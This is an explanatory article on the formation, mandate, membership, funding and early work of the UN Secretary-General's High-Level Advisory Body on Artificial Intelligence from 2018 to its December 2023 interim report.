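# The UN Secretary-General's High-Level Advisory Body on AI: formation, mandate and membership

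## From a 2020 proposal to the Secretary-General's decision, 2018 to July 2023

The Secretary-General's High-Level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence (the Advisory Body) was a group of 39 people whom UN Secretary-General António Guterres convened on 26 October 2023 to advise on the international governance of AI. They served in a personal capacity, not on behalf of an employer or a government. They wrote two reports, and the final one, *Governing AI for Humanity*, came out in September 2024. Guterres had first announced an advisory body on AI more than three years before he convened this one, and his plans for it changed several times in between.

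### What a Secretary-General can set up alone

The Secretary-General runs the UN's permanent staff, the Secretariat, but the Member States, the 193 countries that vote in the General Assembly, make the decisions that commit the organisation. He can invite experts to study a problem and report to him without asking the Assembly first, which is one use of what diplomats call his convening power. The experts can only advise, and no government has to act on what they write. No Secretary-General could have created the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) this way. Its inspectors check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, and it rests on a statute that governments negotiated and ratified.

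The Secretary-General's Envoy on Technology (the Tech Envoy) advised the UN's leadership on technology and was a first point of contact at the UN for governments, companies and civil society. The Envoy's Office (OSET) later housed the Advisory Body's secretariat. The Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital policy, was still a plan in the summer of 2023. Member States adopted it at the Summit of the Future in September 2024.

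### The High-level Panel and the Roadmap

Guterres had convened an advisory group on digital policy before. On 12 July 2018, according to the research institute IISD (2019), he set up the High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation, co-chaired by the philanthropist Melinda Gates and Jack Ma, a founder of the Chinese company Alibaba. Its 20 members served in their personal capacities, met in person in September 2018 and January 2019, and submitted their report, *The Age of Digital Interdependence* (2019), on 10 June 2019. Amandeep Singh Gill, an Indian diplomat, was the Panel's executive director and co-lead. The 2023 Advisory Body closely followed this pattern of a fixed group of individuals working for about a year and publishing their advice, but the 2020 proposal did not.

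According to Digital Watch's *Digital cooperation*, the Panel thought that humans should remain accountable for autonomous systems and that machines should not make life-and-death decisions. Its ideas for new institutions dealt with digital cooperation as a whole. The separate body for AI emerged from the follow-up, in which the Secretariat contacted Member States and more than 300 organisations and set up eight round tables to discuss the Panel's recommendations. Six "champions" led the round table on AI: the governments of Finland and France, the UN's cultural and scientific agency UNESCO, the UN data initiative Global Pulse, the Future of Life Institute (a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology) and the office of Fabrizio Hochschild, the UN official who coordinated the exercise. OpenAI, DeepMind, Microsoft, Tsinghua University and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence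 took part, as did eleven governments, though not those of the United States or China.

These talks led to the United Nations' *Roadmap for Digital Cooperation*, a report in Guterres's own name that he launched on 11 June 2020. In it, he described three gaps. Developing countries were largely absent from the prominent forums on AI. There was no common platform to bring together the more than 160 existing sets of AI principles. Public administrations lacked the expertise to oversee AI or use it for the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's development targets for 2030.

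As a remedy, Guterres proposed "a multi-stakeholder advisory body on global artificial intelligence cooperation". Interested companies, academic institutions and civil society groups would be members alongside Member States and UN entities, so the seats would go to institutions rather than individuals. The body would advise Guterres and "the international community". It could also serve as a forum for members to share good practice, exchange views on technical standards and compliance, and spread the work of other UN entities. Guterres did not set a number of seats, a closing date or a method for choosing which of the 193 governments would sit on it.

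The plan's aims were also modest. The United Nations' one-page summary, *Artificial Intelligence*, lists the body's purposes as building capacity, widening representation in global discussions and harnessing AI for the Sustainable Development Goals. The list does not include options for new international rules or institutions, which became the main work of the group Guterres eventually convened.

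### Three years without a body

The Tech Envoy was to carry out the Roadmap. Guterres had promised the post in a 2019 speech but had not yet filled it. He appointed Hochschild on 22 January 2021, according to the United Nations' *Secretary-General Appoints Fabrizio Hochschild Drummond of Chile as Envoy on Technology*. Five days later, Politico reported, Hochschild was on paid leave. Women who had worked for him had complained to the UN's internal investigators of harassment and abuse of authority. Three women had complained according to Reuters' *UN chief puts technology envoy on leave over harassment inquiry* (2021), and four according to a later report, *UN Signals That the Search for a New Tech Envoy May Be Underway* (2021), by PassBlue, a news site that covers the UN. Hochschild denied wrongdoing and challenged the investigation's findings, which the UN did not make public at the time.

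Guterres apparently could not name a successor while the case was open. In October 2021, PassBlue found that Maria-Francesca Spatolisano, an assistant secretary-general from the UN's economic and social department, was temporarily leading OSET, with three other people who had come from Hochschild's previous office. The Envoy's post depended on extrabudgetary funding, which is voluntary money outside the regular budget that Member States approve. It came mainly from European countries and foundations, and the budget ran only from February to December 2021. That December the UN decided not to renew Hochschild's contract, and he appealed. OSET had no permanent head at work until the following summer, when Guterres chose Gill, the former director of the High-level Panel. The United Nations' *Secretary-General Appoints Amandeep Singh Gill of India Envoy on Technology* announced the choice on 10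 June 2022, more than sixteen months after Hochschild went on leave.

The AI body was still under consultation in 2021. The United Nations' *Implementing the Secretary-General's Roadmap for Digital Cooperation* (2021), a progress update from April, lists it as a proposal under discussion, with an online platform for comments. In December, Spatolisano still called it a "proposal" in the United Nations' *Remarks at International AI Cooperation and Governance Forum 2021* (2021), where she stressed that the Global South had to have a part in it. An undated entry on the website of ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, describes OSET as "coordinating the implementation" of the plan and still describes the members as "relevant entities" rather than people.

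The vacancy must explain a good part of this delay. A handful of staff on short-term donor money, under an acting head with another job, were poorly placed to negotiate a new institution. But the vacancy can't explain all of it, because Gill had been in office for a year before Guterres decided to go ahead. The 2020 design was probably also an obstacle. To seat Member States, Guterres would have had to choose among governments or let them bargain over the places, whereas he could form a panel of individuals simply by inviting them. He also faced little outside pressure to hurry until the end of 2022.

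### Policy Brief 5 and the decision of summer 2023

In the 2020 Roadmap, Guterres's examples of AI were navigation, content recommendations, genome research, deepfakes and autonomous weapons. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In *Secretary-General's remarks to the Security Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Guterres told the Council that ChatGPT had reached 100 million users in two months and that generative AI, which produces text and images on request, had left him "shocked and impressed".

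His first formal response came in May 2023 with Policy Brief 5, the United Nations' *A Global Digital Compact* (2023), one of a series of papers setting out his proposals for the Summit of the Future. Its passages on AI are much sharper than those of 2020. He wrote that companies were racing to bring AI to market before anyone had properly assessed the consequences, that self-regulation by industry was not enough, and that it was harder to market a soft toy than a chatbot. He also took up ideas from another group of his advisers, the High-level Advisory Board on Effective Multilateralism, which had suggested a fund for research on existential risks from AI. The board also wanted governments to agree on a timeline for a global AI architecture. *A Global Architecture for Artificial Intelligence*, a technical note from the United Nations University, develops that recommendation further.

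In 2020 Guterres had written that he intended to establish the advisory body, but now he listed it among the things that Member States should do within the framework of the Compact. (The sentence reads "Global Data Compact", apparently a slip, since that is the name of a different proposal elsewhere in the brief.) The members could include experts from Member States, UN entities, industry representatives, academic institutions and civil society groups. They would "meet regularly" to consider new governance arrangements in regions, countries and industries, and could advise on how to make standards compatible with one another and with human rights law. They could also publish their conclusions and, where relevant, recommend options for international measures.

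This version was the closest to a permanent institution, and a decision by governments would have given it more standing than any group the Secretary-General set up himself. But Member States were not due to agree on the Compact until the Summit of the Future in September 2024, so a body that depended on it could hardly have begun work for another sixteen months.

On 12 June 2023, Guterres gave a press briefing on disinformation, which the UN published as *Secretary-General Urges Broad Engagement from All Stakeholders*. An Associated Press reporter asked whether he should use the UN's power to convene, which the reporter called its greatest power, to start a discussion on AI at once. Guterres answered that he would not compete with an AI summit that a Member State had already announced for that year (the United Kingdom held it in November), and that serious work had to come before any summit.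 He then said he intended to create a high-level advisory body on AI, but not until just after the September summit on the Sustainable Development Goals, because Member States wanted nothing to draw attention from that meeting.

In the same answer he announced a scientific advisory board, which is easy to confuse with the Advisory Body. He planned to appoint it within days. Its members would be outside experts, including two AI specialists, and the chief scientists of UN agencies such as ITU and UNESCO. The two groups remained separate but had some overlap in membership. An OECD biography of Gill lists him as a member of both. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the General Assembly established later, is a third body.

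Reporters were more interested in a third idea, an agency for AI along the lines of the IAEA. Guterres said he would look favourably on one, and praised the IAEA as "a very solid, knowledge-based institution" with some limited regulatory functions. Nabil (2023), in *Global AI Governance and the UN*, notes similar calls from Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, and from Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, who Guterres said at the briefing had recently met the UN's senior managers. Nabil counts Guterres and Gill among the supporters of a global agency, which is fair, but when a reporter pressed Guterres for details, he added that "only Member States can create it, not the Secretariat of the United Nations". The most he could set up himself was a group to advise on one.

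Guterres put the two ideas in order on 18 July 2023, when the Security Council, at the United Kingdom's invitation, held its first debate on AI. He welcomed calls "from some Member States" for a new UN entity and named three models for it: the IAEA, the International Civil Aviation Organization and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. The IAEA carries out inspections, the aviation body sets technical standards for airlines and airports, and the climate panel assesses published research but has no regulatory role. By naming all three, he left open what the new entity would do beyond administering "internationally-agreed mechanisms of monitoring and governance". He also gave reasons why the nuclear precedent might not apply to AI: powerful models were already available to the public, software crosses borders with very little trace, and private companies lead the field to a degree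 seen in few other strategic technologies.

Guterres said that he was convening a multi-stakeholder "High-Level Advisory Board" (later "Body") as "a first step", and that it would report on the options for global AI governance by the end of the year. The table compares this announcement with the earlier versions.

| | Roadmap, June 2020 | Policy Brief 5, May 2023 | Press briefing, 12 June 2023 | Security Council, 18 July 2023 |
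|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founder | Secretary-General | Member States, within the Compact | Secretary-General | Secretary-General |
| Members | Institutions: Member States, UN entities, companies, universities, civil society groups | Member State experts and industry representatives, with UN entities, universities and civil society groups | Not specified | "Multistakeholder", otherwise not specified |
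| Task | Guidance, and a forum for sharing practice | Regular review of governance arrangements, with recommendations where relevant | Preparing UN initiatives on AI | A report on options for global AI governance |
| Timing | No start or end date | After agreement on the Compact; no end date | Start after the September 2023 summit | Report by the end of 2023 |

The United Nations' *Multistakeholder Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence*, OSET's web page from the time of formation, describes the new group as "initially proposed in 2020" in the Roadmap. The group did grow out of that proposal, but by July 2023 the planned standing forum had become a body that had to write a report by a set date. If Guterres also kept to his June timetable, members would have about three months between their first meeting and the deadline. He had still not said how he would choose them or whether they would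 serve as individuals or represent their institutions.

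## The call for nominations and the 39 members, August to October 2023

### Nominations

Guterres chose individuals over institutions as members in August 2023, when the UN opened a public call for experts to serve in a personal capacity. Anyone could nominate themselves or someone else. The UN announced the call by email on 9 August, and Moreira forwarded the message to a civil society mailing list the next day (*UN Public Call now open for Nominations to Global Advisory Body*, 2023). The call closed on 31 August.

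According to the UN's call for nominations, candidates needed "leading, relevant expertise" in AI governance or in a field that uses AI. Present and former government experts could apply, as could people from industry, civil society and academia. The UN would judge them on their suitability, capacity and willingness to contribute. The terms of reference, annexed to the advisory body's final report, add that the membership should be balanced by gender, age, geography and area of expertise. Neither text sets a quota or reserves seats for a sector, so Guterres was almost free to choose the members he wanted.

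OSET sent Member States a separate call for nominations with the terms of reference attached, according to TIME, which saw the document. Governments could now nominate people without having a claim to a seat, which avoided the main difficulty of the 2020 plan. Gill told TIME on 30 August that the public call had brought in more than 1,600 nominations and that he expected over 2,000 with those from Member States. The UN later gave the final figure as "over 2,000", or about fifty nominations per seat.

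### The choice

Gill said OSET would draw up a shortlist with input from other UN organisations, and Guterres would choose the members from it. The terms of reference also give the choice to the Secretary-General. But *What the U.N.'s AI Advisory Group Will Do* (Henshall, 2023) reported that a senior UN official told reporters the day before the launch that OSET had selected the group, with input from bodies such as UNESCO. Both accounts can be true if Guterres mostly approved the names OSET proposed. How many names he saw, and whether he changed any, is not public.

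OSET wrote in *Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence*, a UN project document that Gill signed in November 2023, that it had run the selection jointly with the UN human rights office, and that the members included notable human rights activists as a result. It added that UN Women, the agency for gender equality, was "invited to help", but the document does not record what UN Women did in response. The document was part of a request for money from a donor fund, so OSET had a reason to make the process look as inclusive as possible.

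The UN has not published the nominations, the shortlist or the reasons for the final choice, nor has it said who nominated the 39 members. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the Chinese, Russian or American members came through their governments or through the public call, or whether any members nominated themselves.

### Why there were 39

The UN first planned a smaller group. An early UN web page, *High-Level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence*, and the terms of reference that OSET sent to Member States both gave a maximum of 32 experts. The terms of reference in the final report instead provide for 38 members "as well as a member Secretary", who was Gill. The RenAIssance Foundation, a Vatican foundation whose scientific director, Paolo Benanti, was one of the members, explained the total of 39 as 38 members plus the Tech Envoy as a permanent member from the Secretariat.

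The UN has not explained the six additional seats. Perhaps Guterres and OSET found it easier to add places than to balance gender, age, region, profession and expertise within 32. Before the increase, TIME asked Gill, whose office housed the secretariat, whether the body might be too unwieldy to control its own report, giving the secretariat outsized influence. He replied that the secretariat would not seek to influence the findings. By October, Gill was also a member of the enlarged body.

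### The launch and the co-chairs

As he had promised, Guterres launched the Advisory Body after the September summit, at a press conference in New York on 26 October 2023, less than a week before the United Kingdom's AI summit. In his remarks, which the UN published as *Stressing Artificial Intelligence Could Power Extraordinary Progress for Humanity*, he recalled watching an AI-generated video of himself giving a speech in flawless Chinese, which he does not speak. He said the group would work independently and was gender-balanced, geographically diverse and drawn from several generations. The UN has not published the members' ages, so only the claims about gender and geography can be checked.

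The UN published the names the same day in *Secretary-General's Advisory Body Members* (2023), which gives a post for each of the 39 members and a country for everyone except Gill. It does not identify any co-chairs. Henshall reported that the members were to select them at their first meeting the next day. By 1 November, the news site ITWeb Africa had named Carme Artigas and James Manyika as co-chairs in *Google exec Manyika to co-chair UN’s AI advisory body* (2023).

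Artigas was Spain's first Secretary of State for digitalisation and AI and had worked in business before joining the government. Manyika, who was born in Zimbabwe, was a senior vice president at Google and its president for research, technology and society, and had earlier led the research arm of the consultancy McKinsey. The terms of reference require two co-chairs but do not specify who picks them. Members may have accepted names that Guterres or OSET proposed, since the group had existed for only one day and ITWeb Africa wrote that the UN had "appointed" Manyika.

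### Members by sector

The official list does not give members' sectors. Judging by their main posts, 15 are academics, nine come from governments and other state institutions, six from companies, and six from nonprofits or civil society. The other three are Gill, a UN official; Ran Balicer, a physician and executive at Israel's largest healthcare organisation; and Rahaf Harfoush, an author and "digital anthropologist" from France.

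The nine from state institutions ranged from a minister to advisers:

- Omar Al Olama, the United Arab Emirates' minister for AI since 2017
- Carme Artigas of Spain
- Anna Christmann, the German government's aerospace coordinator and a member of parliament
- He Ruimin, Singapore's chief AI officer
- Haksoo Ko, the head of South Korea's data protection authority
- Estela Aranha, an adviser to Brazil's justice minister
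- Philip Thigo, an adviser to Kenya's government
- Latifa Al-Abdulkarim, a member of Saudi Arabia's Shura Council
- Jimena Viveros, chief of staff to a justice of Mexico's Supreme Court

Four of the six company members worked for firms that develop or distribute AI models: Manyika of Google; Mira Murati, chief technology officer of OpenAI; Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer; and Nazneen Rajani, a research lead at Hugging Face, which hosts openly available models. The other two were Hiroaki Kitano, chief technology officer of Sony, and Ian Bremmer, founder of the political risk consultancy Eurasia Group. No member came from a Chinese technology company, although a founder of Alibaba had co-chaired the High-level Panel of 2018.

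Members from civil society included Nighat Dad, who runs the Digital Rights Foundation in Pakistan; Mohamed Farahat, an Egyptian lawyer active in internet governance; and Abeba Birhane, a cognitive scientist who audits AI training data and was advising the Mozilla Foundation. Vilas Dhar headed a philanthropic foundation, Sharad Sharma had co-founded an Indian technology think tank, and Jaan Tallinn, an engineer behind Skype, had co-founded a Cambridge research centre on existential risk.

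The academics included the computer scientists Wendy Hall of Southampton and Andreas Krause of ETH Zurich; Zhang Linghan, a Chinese scholar of algorithm regulation; and Benanti, a Franciscan friar who teaches ethics in Rome. Emma Ruttkamp-Bloem, a South African philosopher, had led the expert group that drafted UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics.

These totals depend on which of a member's jobs one counts. The biographies in the UN's *Members of the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence*, a later version of the list, show that many members worked in several sectors. Al-Abdulkarim was also an assistant professor of computer science, and Ko was on leave from a law chair. Marietje Schaake, listed as a policy director at Stanford University, was a former member of the European Parliament and a special adviser to a vice-president of the European Commission. Krause had co-founded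 an AI company. Tallinn and Sharma, counted above as civil society, both invested in start-ups, and Tallinn had been an investor and director at DeepMind before Google bought it. Anna Abramova directed the AI centre at MGIMO, a university that belongs to Russia's foreign ministry.

### Members by region

Guterres told reporters at Davos in January 2024 that the members were "fifty per cent from the north and 50 from the south", according to the UN transcript, and that women outnumbered men by one. The official list also has 20 women and 19 men, counting Gill. By nationality, the north-south split was nearly even, with 20 members from the north and 19 from the south, if "north" means the Western and Eastern European groups plus Japan and South Korea.

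The members are less evenly distributed across the UN's own regional groups. The table sorts them by nationality, with Gill under India, and compares each group's share of members with its number of Member States, taken from the final report. The last column instead sorts members by the region where their main employer was based, except that Gill, who worked for the UN, stays under India.

| Regional group | Members by nationality | Share of seats | Member States in the group | Share of Member States | Members by employer's location |
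|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Western Europe and others | 14 | 36% | 29 | 15% | 19 |
| Asia-Pacific | 12 | 31% | 54 | 28% | 11 |
| Africa | 6 | 15% | 54 | 28% | 4 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 4 | 10% | 33 | 17% | 3 |
| Eastern Europe | 3 | 8% | 23 | 12% | 2 |

"Others" in the first group includes the United States, Israel and New Zealand. If Guterres had allotted the 39 seats in proportion to the number of states, that group would have had six and Africa eleven. Africa got six, a modest number for a body meant to bring in countries that other AI forums had left out. Some gap was to be expected, because the terms of reference did not require proportionality and expertise in AI is unevenly spread.

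The UN's figure of 33 countries is correct only if both of Virginia Dignum's nationalities count. The list gives Dignum, a professor in Sweden, as Portuguese and Dutch. Schaake was also Dutch, so the total without Portugal is 32. The United States had three members, and China, Japan and India had two each. India had three if Gill is included.

Nationality is also a poor guide to where members worked. Manyika of Google was listed under Zimbabwe, Murati of OpenAI under Albania, Crampton of Microsoft under New Zealand and Rajani of Hugging Face under India. None of the three members listed under the United States worked for an American AI company. Nine members in all had their main post at an American organisation, including Birhane at Mozilla and Schaake at Stanford. The Argentine member, Maria Vanina Martinez Posse, worked at a research institute in Barcelona.

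Counting members by employer instead of nationality makes the north–south split 24 to 15. Nationality still matters, since someone who grew up and studied in Harare may well see things that a colleague from California misses. But people who worry about whose interests a member might favour will usually want to know the employer first. The later official list omits members' countries.

### What "personal capacity" meant in practice

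Members served as individuals, so their advice did not commit their employers to anything, their employers were not supposed to give them instructions, and they held their seats personally rather than through their jobs.

Members kept their seats when they changed jobs. Rajani stayed on after leaving Hugging Face to found a company, Collinear AI. Artigas left the Spanish government in December 2023, according to Newsbook (2024), a Spanish technology news site, and Mayte Ledo took over her post in January. Artigas remained co-chair rather than passing the seat to Ledo, and the UN added the word "Former" to her title. At a press conference in Geneva in August 2024, recorded in the UN's *Office of the Secretary-General's Envoy on Technology* (2024), Artigas said "I'm not representing Spain at all" and called the group totally independent.

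Members' independence from the jobs they still held is harder to judge. Ministers and regulators could keep working on national policy while they advised the UN on international policy. In late 2023 Artigas was co-chairing the Advisory Body while leading negotiations on the European Union's AI Act for the Spanish presidency of the EU Council. Manyika was vice chair of a committee that advises the US president on AI. At Davos he cited both roles as strengths, because members were bringing in the discussions they had elsewhere. Kitano made a similar point, but insisted that members had given their own views as individual experts, not those of their organisations.

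Guterres was less careful about the distinction. In the same conversation he described the members as "representing governments, the private sector, the academia, the civil society". When a reporter from Politico asked whether China would play a constructive role in AI governance, he cited the "two very active Chinese members of the group" and then what Xi Jinping had told him. If those members sat only as individuals, their activity was not evidence of Beijing's intentions. The UN's aims were in tension, because it wanted members who were independent of governments and companies but could also show that governments and companies supported the effort.

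Outsiders cannot tell from the final report whether members followed their employers' positions, because it records a "majority consensus" that no member had to endorse in full and does not attribute any view or dissent to a named person.

### Conflicts of interest

Neither the public call nor the terms of reference contains a rule on conflicts of interest, such as a requirement that members disclose investments and outside income or withdraw from discussions that affect their employer. If the UN collected disclosures privately, it has not published them. When reporters raised the matter before the launch, the senior UN official replied, according to Henshall, that "impartiality will come about organically" from putting the various interests together on the table.

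This argument has some merit. A Microsoft executive who argued for self-regulation would have had to persuade Dad, Birhane and several regulators. But the method works only for interests that the other members know about, and it gives the public no way to check. A short register of interests would have taken little effort.

The rules allowed Artigas to join a consultancy's advisory board while she was co-chair. On 10 September 2024 the communications consultancy LLYC (2024) announced that she was returning to its advisory board in Spain, and introduced her as co-chair of the Advisory Body. She had resigned from the board in 2020 after her appointment to the Spanish government. The Advisory Body's final report was published nine days after the announcement and was presumably already complete, so the appointment is unlikely to have affected it.

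### Criticism of the composition

At the Geneva press conference, a reporter for The UN Brief asked whether technology companies had too much say in the Advisory Body. Artigas said she did not see any over-representation and that many members came from NGOs and academia. She added that a co-chair sometimes had to referee between them. Seydina Moussa Ndiaye, a Senegalese computer scientist and fellow member, said that a process meant to bring everyone together needed the companies too, and that he saw no problem with including them.

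Artigas was right about the numbers, since company employees held six of the 39 seats. The critics have a better argument in that one of the six was a co-chair and the companies with the most at stake were all American. Still, an industry lobby would not have written the final report, which states that the development of AI "cannot be left to the whims of markets alone" and that compliance with existing principles is too often voluntary.

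In the summer of 2024, Fiona Alexander, a former US Commerce Department official, called the UN's way of working secretive and opaque in an article for CEPA, a Washington think tank that works on transatlantic relations. She also reported fears among the United States and its allies that UN involvement would allow China and other autocracies to control AI. Her charge of opacity fits the selection of members well. The membership gives less support to the fear of autocratic control, since two Chinese members, one Russian, one Emirati and one Saudi sat alongside 14 from the Western group. Alexander did not claim that any of them had steered the work, and her main complaint was about how the Secretariat was handling the negotiations on the Global Digital Compact. Guterres had said at Davos that he gave the members no instructions and that their discussions were not politicised, and Manyika agreed.

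No member came from a trade union, although the effect of AI on jobs was among the first things reporters asked about in Geneva. Nor did any member come from Canada, Nigeria, Indonesia or the Pacific islands. Only two members, Birhane and Ndiaye, were nationals of countries on the UN's list of least developed countries, and only Ndiaye was working in one.

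## The terms of reference and the work done under them, October 2023 to September 2024

### The mandate

The terms of reference in the UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence's final report required the 39 members to "undertake analysis and advance recommendations for the international governance of artificial intelligence". Guterres convened them for one year, with an option to extend, and they had to submit two reports to him. The first, due by 31 December 2023, was to be a high-level analysis of the options for international governance. The second, due by 31 August 2024, was to build on feedback to the first. It "may provide detailed recommendations" on a new international agency, covering its functions, its form and how soon governments would set it up.

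The body's members could only advise, like any group that a Secretary-General sets up alone. Guterres told reporters at Davos in January 2024 that the next steps depended on the members' suggestions and the Member States' decisions, according to the UN transcript. He added that the UN had "no power and no money", which he called an enormous advantage because it left the organisation with no interests to protect.

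The terms of reference also set limits. Members had to avoid duplicating existing forums, work through existing partners where they could, and "fully respect current UN structures as well as national, regional, and industry prerogatives". Most of this is ordinary diplomatic caution, which reassured governments and protected UN agencies such as ITU and UNESCO from a group that might recommend moving their work elsewhere. The mention of industry is stranger, because companies have nothing comparable to governments' legal authority over AI within their borders, and the terms of reference do not explain what industry's prerogatives are. On a broad reading, members could not have recommended rules that companies disliked. They evidently did not read it that way, since they wrote in the final report that the concentration of decision-making in the AI industry "cannot be justified".

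At the launch, Guterres described a wider task than the terms of reference do. In the United Nations' *Press Remarks Launching High-Level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), he promised preliminary recommendations by the end of the year on international governance, a shared understanding of risks, and the opportunities and "enablers" that would help AI speed up progress on the Sustainable Development Goals. Of these three areas, the terms of reference include only governance, and they require options, not recommendations, in the first report. Guterres did not mention an agency, but he tied the work to the negotiations on the Global Digital Compact, which the terms of reference leave out, and asked members to consult "transparently" as well as widely.

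### Working groups and meetings

The members first met online on 27 October 2023, according to draft slides by the UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence. They met in person three times, in New York on 7 and 8 December, in Geneva from 11 to 13 March 2024, and in Singapore on 28 and 29 May. Between meetings, they divided into working groups that roughly followed Guterres's three areas. Manyika told reporters at Davos that one group covered opportunities and enablers, one covered risks and challenges, and several covered governance. One of the governance groups dealt with international norms, including human rights.

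Besides the two co-chairs, the terms of reference provide for an Executive Committee with members from every stakeholder group. The final report does not list the committee's members, so outsiders can't check whether it included civil society, for example. The report names Ian Bremmer and Marietje Schaake as co-rapporteurs, a role the terms of reference do not mention. A rapporteur usually oversees the writing of a group's report. GZERO Media, Bremmer's news outlet, disclosed his position when it covered the final report in *The UN unveils plan for AI*.

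Counts of the meetings vary widely. Manyika said that "by one count" members had held 400 in just over two months, or six or seven a day. The draft slides give more than 40 working group meetings, and the final report cites more than a hundred virtual discussions over the whole year. Manyika's figure probably includes every call between a few members.

### Consultations

Manyika said that before the interim report, members talked to other parts of the UN and to outsiders "to some extent", but mostly to one another. The main consultations ran from January to May 2024. They started with a meeting on 12 January at which, he recalled, about 18 countries commented on the interim report.

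The final report lists 47 engagements in this period. They include briefings for Member States and the Latin American and Caribbean group, visits to China and Silicon Valley, and sessions with the Inter-Parliamentary Union and a committee that advises the US government on AI. Some were appearances at events held by others, such as the Mobile World Congress. The report assigns 15 to Europe, two more to Eastern Europe, ten to a "global" category and only two to Africa. In January, Manyika expected one of the year's main meetings to take place in East Africa, probably Kenya. The members never held a plenary in Africa, though they wanted to correct the continent's absence from AI governance.

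Members and OSET also held "deep dives", online discussions with a total of more than 500 specialists, between 29 March and 24 May. The text of the final report puts the number of sessions at 18, but its annex lists 19, on 15 subjects. The draft slides give 18 on one page and 16 on another. Peace and security had three sessions, agriculture and standards two each, and subjects such as children, faith, health and the future of work one each. Organisations and individuals also sent about 250 written submissions.

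At the members' request, OSET surveyed experts on the risks of AI from 13 to 25 May 2024. In their answers, 348 people from 68 countries rated their concern about 14 kinds of harm. OSET then invited over 1,000 people to answer a survey on opportunities from 9 to 21 August, and 121 replied. Both lists of invitees started from OSET's and the members' own contacts, including people from the deep dives, so the surveys show the views of this network rather than those of AI experts in general. About half the respondents to each survey were nationals of states in the Western European and Others group, which has 15% of Member States. OSET had originally planned a portal with regularly updated risk assessments, but the final report contains a single round of the risk survey.

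### OSET as secretariat, and its critics

OSET handled almost all the work supporting the members' discussions. It led the support team under a UN project document of November 2023, which covers agendas, minutes, research, drafting, publicity and outreach. Gill also chaired a group of leaders from other UN organisations working on AI, met the support team every month, and was a member of the Advisory Body himself.

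OSET was to clear all communications about the work of the Advisory Body or its secretariat, unless the parties agreed otherwise in writing. The document's list of risks suggests a reason: OSET thought that people might misrepresent the group's work in public. The rule belonged to an agreement among UN offices and may not have covered members who spoke for themselves. Several of them published articles around the release of the final report. The one by Nazneen Rajani, in *Fortune*, ran under the headline "AI development is being hijacked by Big Tech and rich nations", which is a good deal blunter than the report. (Editors usually write the headlines.)

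Guterres's remark about having no interests to protect does not describe OSET well. The final report's seven recommendations include a small AI office within the Secretariat, reporting to the Secretary-General, to support the other proposals. OSET already dealt with technology within the Secretariat and was an obvious candidate to grow into such an office. Gill has headed its successor since January 2025, according to the United Nations' *About the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies*. The members argued reasonably that one office could serve a scientific panel, a policy dialogue and the other new bodies more cheaply than several. But the case would be easier to trust if the head of OSET had not been a member of the advisory body, or if someone else had provided its secretariat.

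Other parts of the UN also had reasons to be wary. Devex's *Biden administration douses UN's AI governance aspirations* reported that the Compact negotiations had started a "turf war" between Gill, who wanted a central role for the UN in AI governance, and agencies such as ITU. The duty to respect current UN structures was meant for disputes like this, but it did not let the agencies veto what members wrote.

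The law professor David Kaye also noticed Gill's influence. In *Evaluating the UN AI Advisory Body Interim Report*, Kaye (2024) wrote that members had obviously worked quickly, "pushed forward by the indefatigable UN Technology Envoy". He meant this more as an excuse for the report's vagueness than as an accusation. He was harsher about the report never mentioning the UN human rights office, an omission he called "glaring". A month before the interim report came out, OSET had written that its team would work closely with that office. The final report mentions the human rights office as one of the UN bodies that could lend staff to the proposed AI office.

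The UN's safeguards against interference were mostly promises. Members served in a personal capacity, Gill had said the secretariat would not seek to influence the findings, and Manyika recalled that Guterres's only instruction was to be independent, ambitious and bold. These safeguards did not separate the people who helped with the drafting from the office that stood to gain from the result.

### Money and donors

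The terms of reference provide for a "small secretariat" and extrabudgetary funding. In November 2023, OSET requested $357,581 from the Digital Cooperation Fund, a pool of donor money. Of this, $264,263 was for UNOPS, the UN's project services office, to arrange the members' travel. The remaining $93,317 was for OSET, including up to $63,317 for consultants to help research and draft the interim report. The United Nations University was a partner in the project but received nothing from this budget.

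The project document was supposed to cover twelve months and three in-person meetings. Its allotment log, however, assigns the entire UNOPS sum to the meeting in New York on 7 and 8 December, at up to about $6,800 per member. The meetings in Geneva and Singapore must therefore have been paid for another way, so the full cost of the Advisory Body was higher than $357,581. The final report does not give a total.

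It does thank 14 donors for money and contributions in kind, without amounts or dates:

- the governments of the Czech Republic, Finland, Germany, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Saudi Arabia, Singapore, Switzerland, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom
- the European Union and the Organisation internationale de la Francophonie, which brings together French-speaking countries
- the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropic organisation

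No technology company is on the list, and neither are the governments of the United States and China.

According to the UN's list of members, four of the donor governments had officials in the group: Germany (Anna Christmann), Saudi Arabia (Latifa Al-Abdulkarim), Singapore (He Ruimin) and the United Arab Emirates (Omar Al Olama). This does not show that governments bought seats. Officials from Spain, South Korea, Brazil, Kenya and Mexico were also members, and their governments are not among the donors. The donations may also have come after Guterres had chosen the members. Still, officials of governments that were paying for the exercise helped judge whether the world needed new AI institutions, and the final report does not point this out.

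Donors to the relevant part of the fund also had a formal channel to OSET. They could join a Project Advisory Group, which was to meet every quarter, hear updates and give "strategic and technical advice". The fund's steering committee, not this group, decided how to allocate the money. OSET rated the risk of taking money from sources "not aligned with UN values" as very high, and relied on the fund's administrators to vet unfamiliar donors. This vetting addressed the risk to the UN's reputation, but not what a respectable donor might want from the report.

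### The interim report

The interim report, about thirty pages long, came out on 21 December 2023, ten days early. It sets out five guiding principles, among them that AI governance should serve the public interest and rest on international law. It also lists seven functions that international institutions might perform. The functions range from regular scientific assessment, like that of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), through common standards and help for developing countries, to the enforcement of binding rules. Members did not choose among the functions or propose an institution to carry them out.

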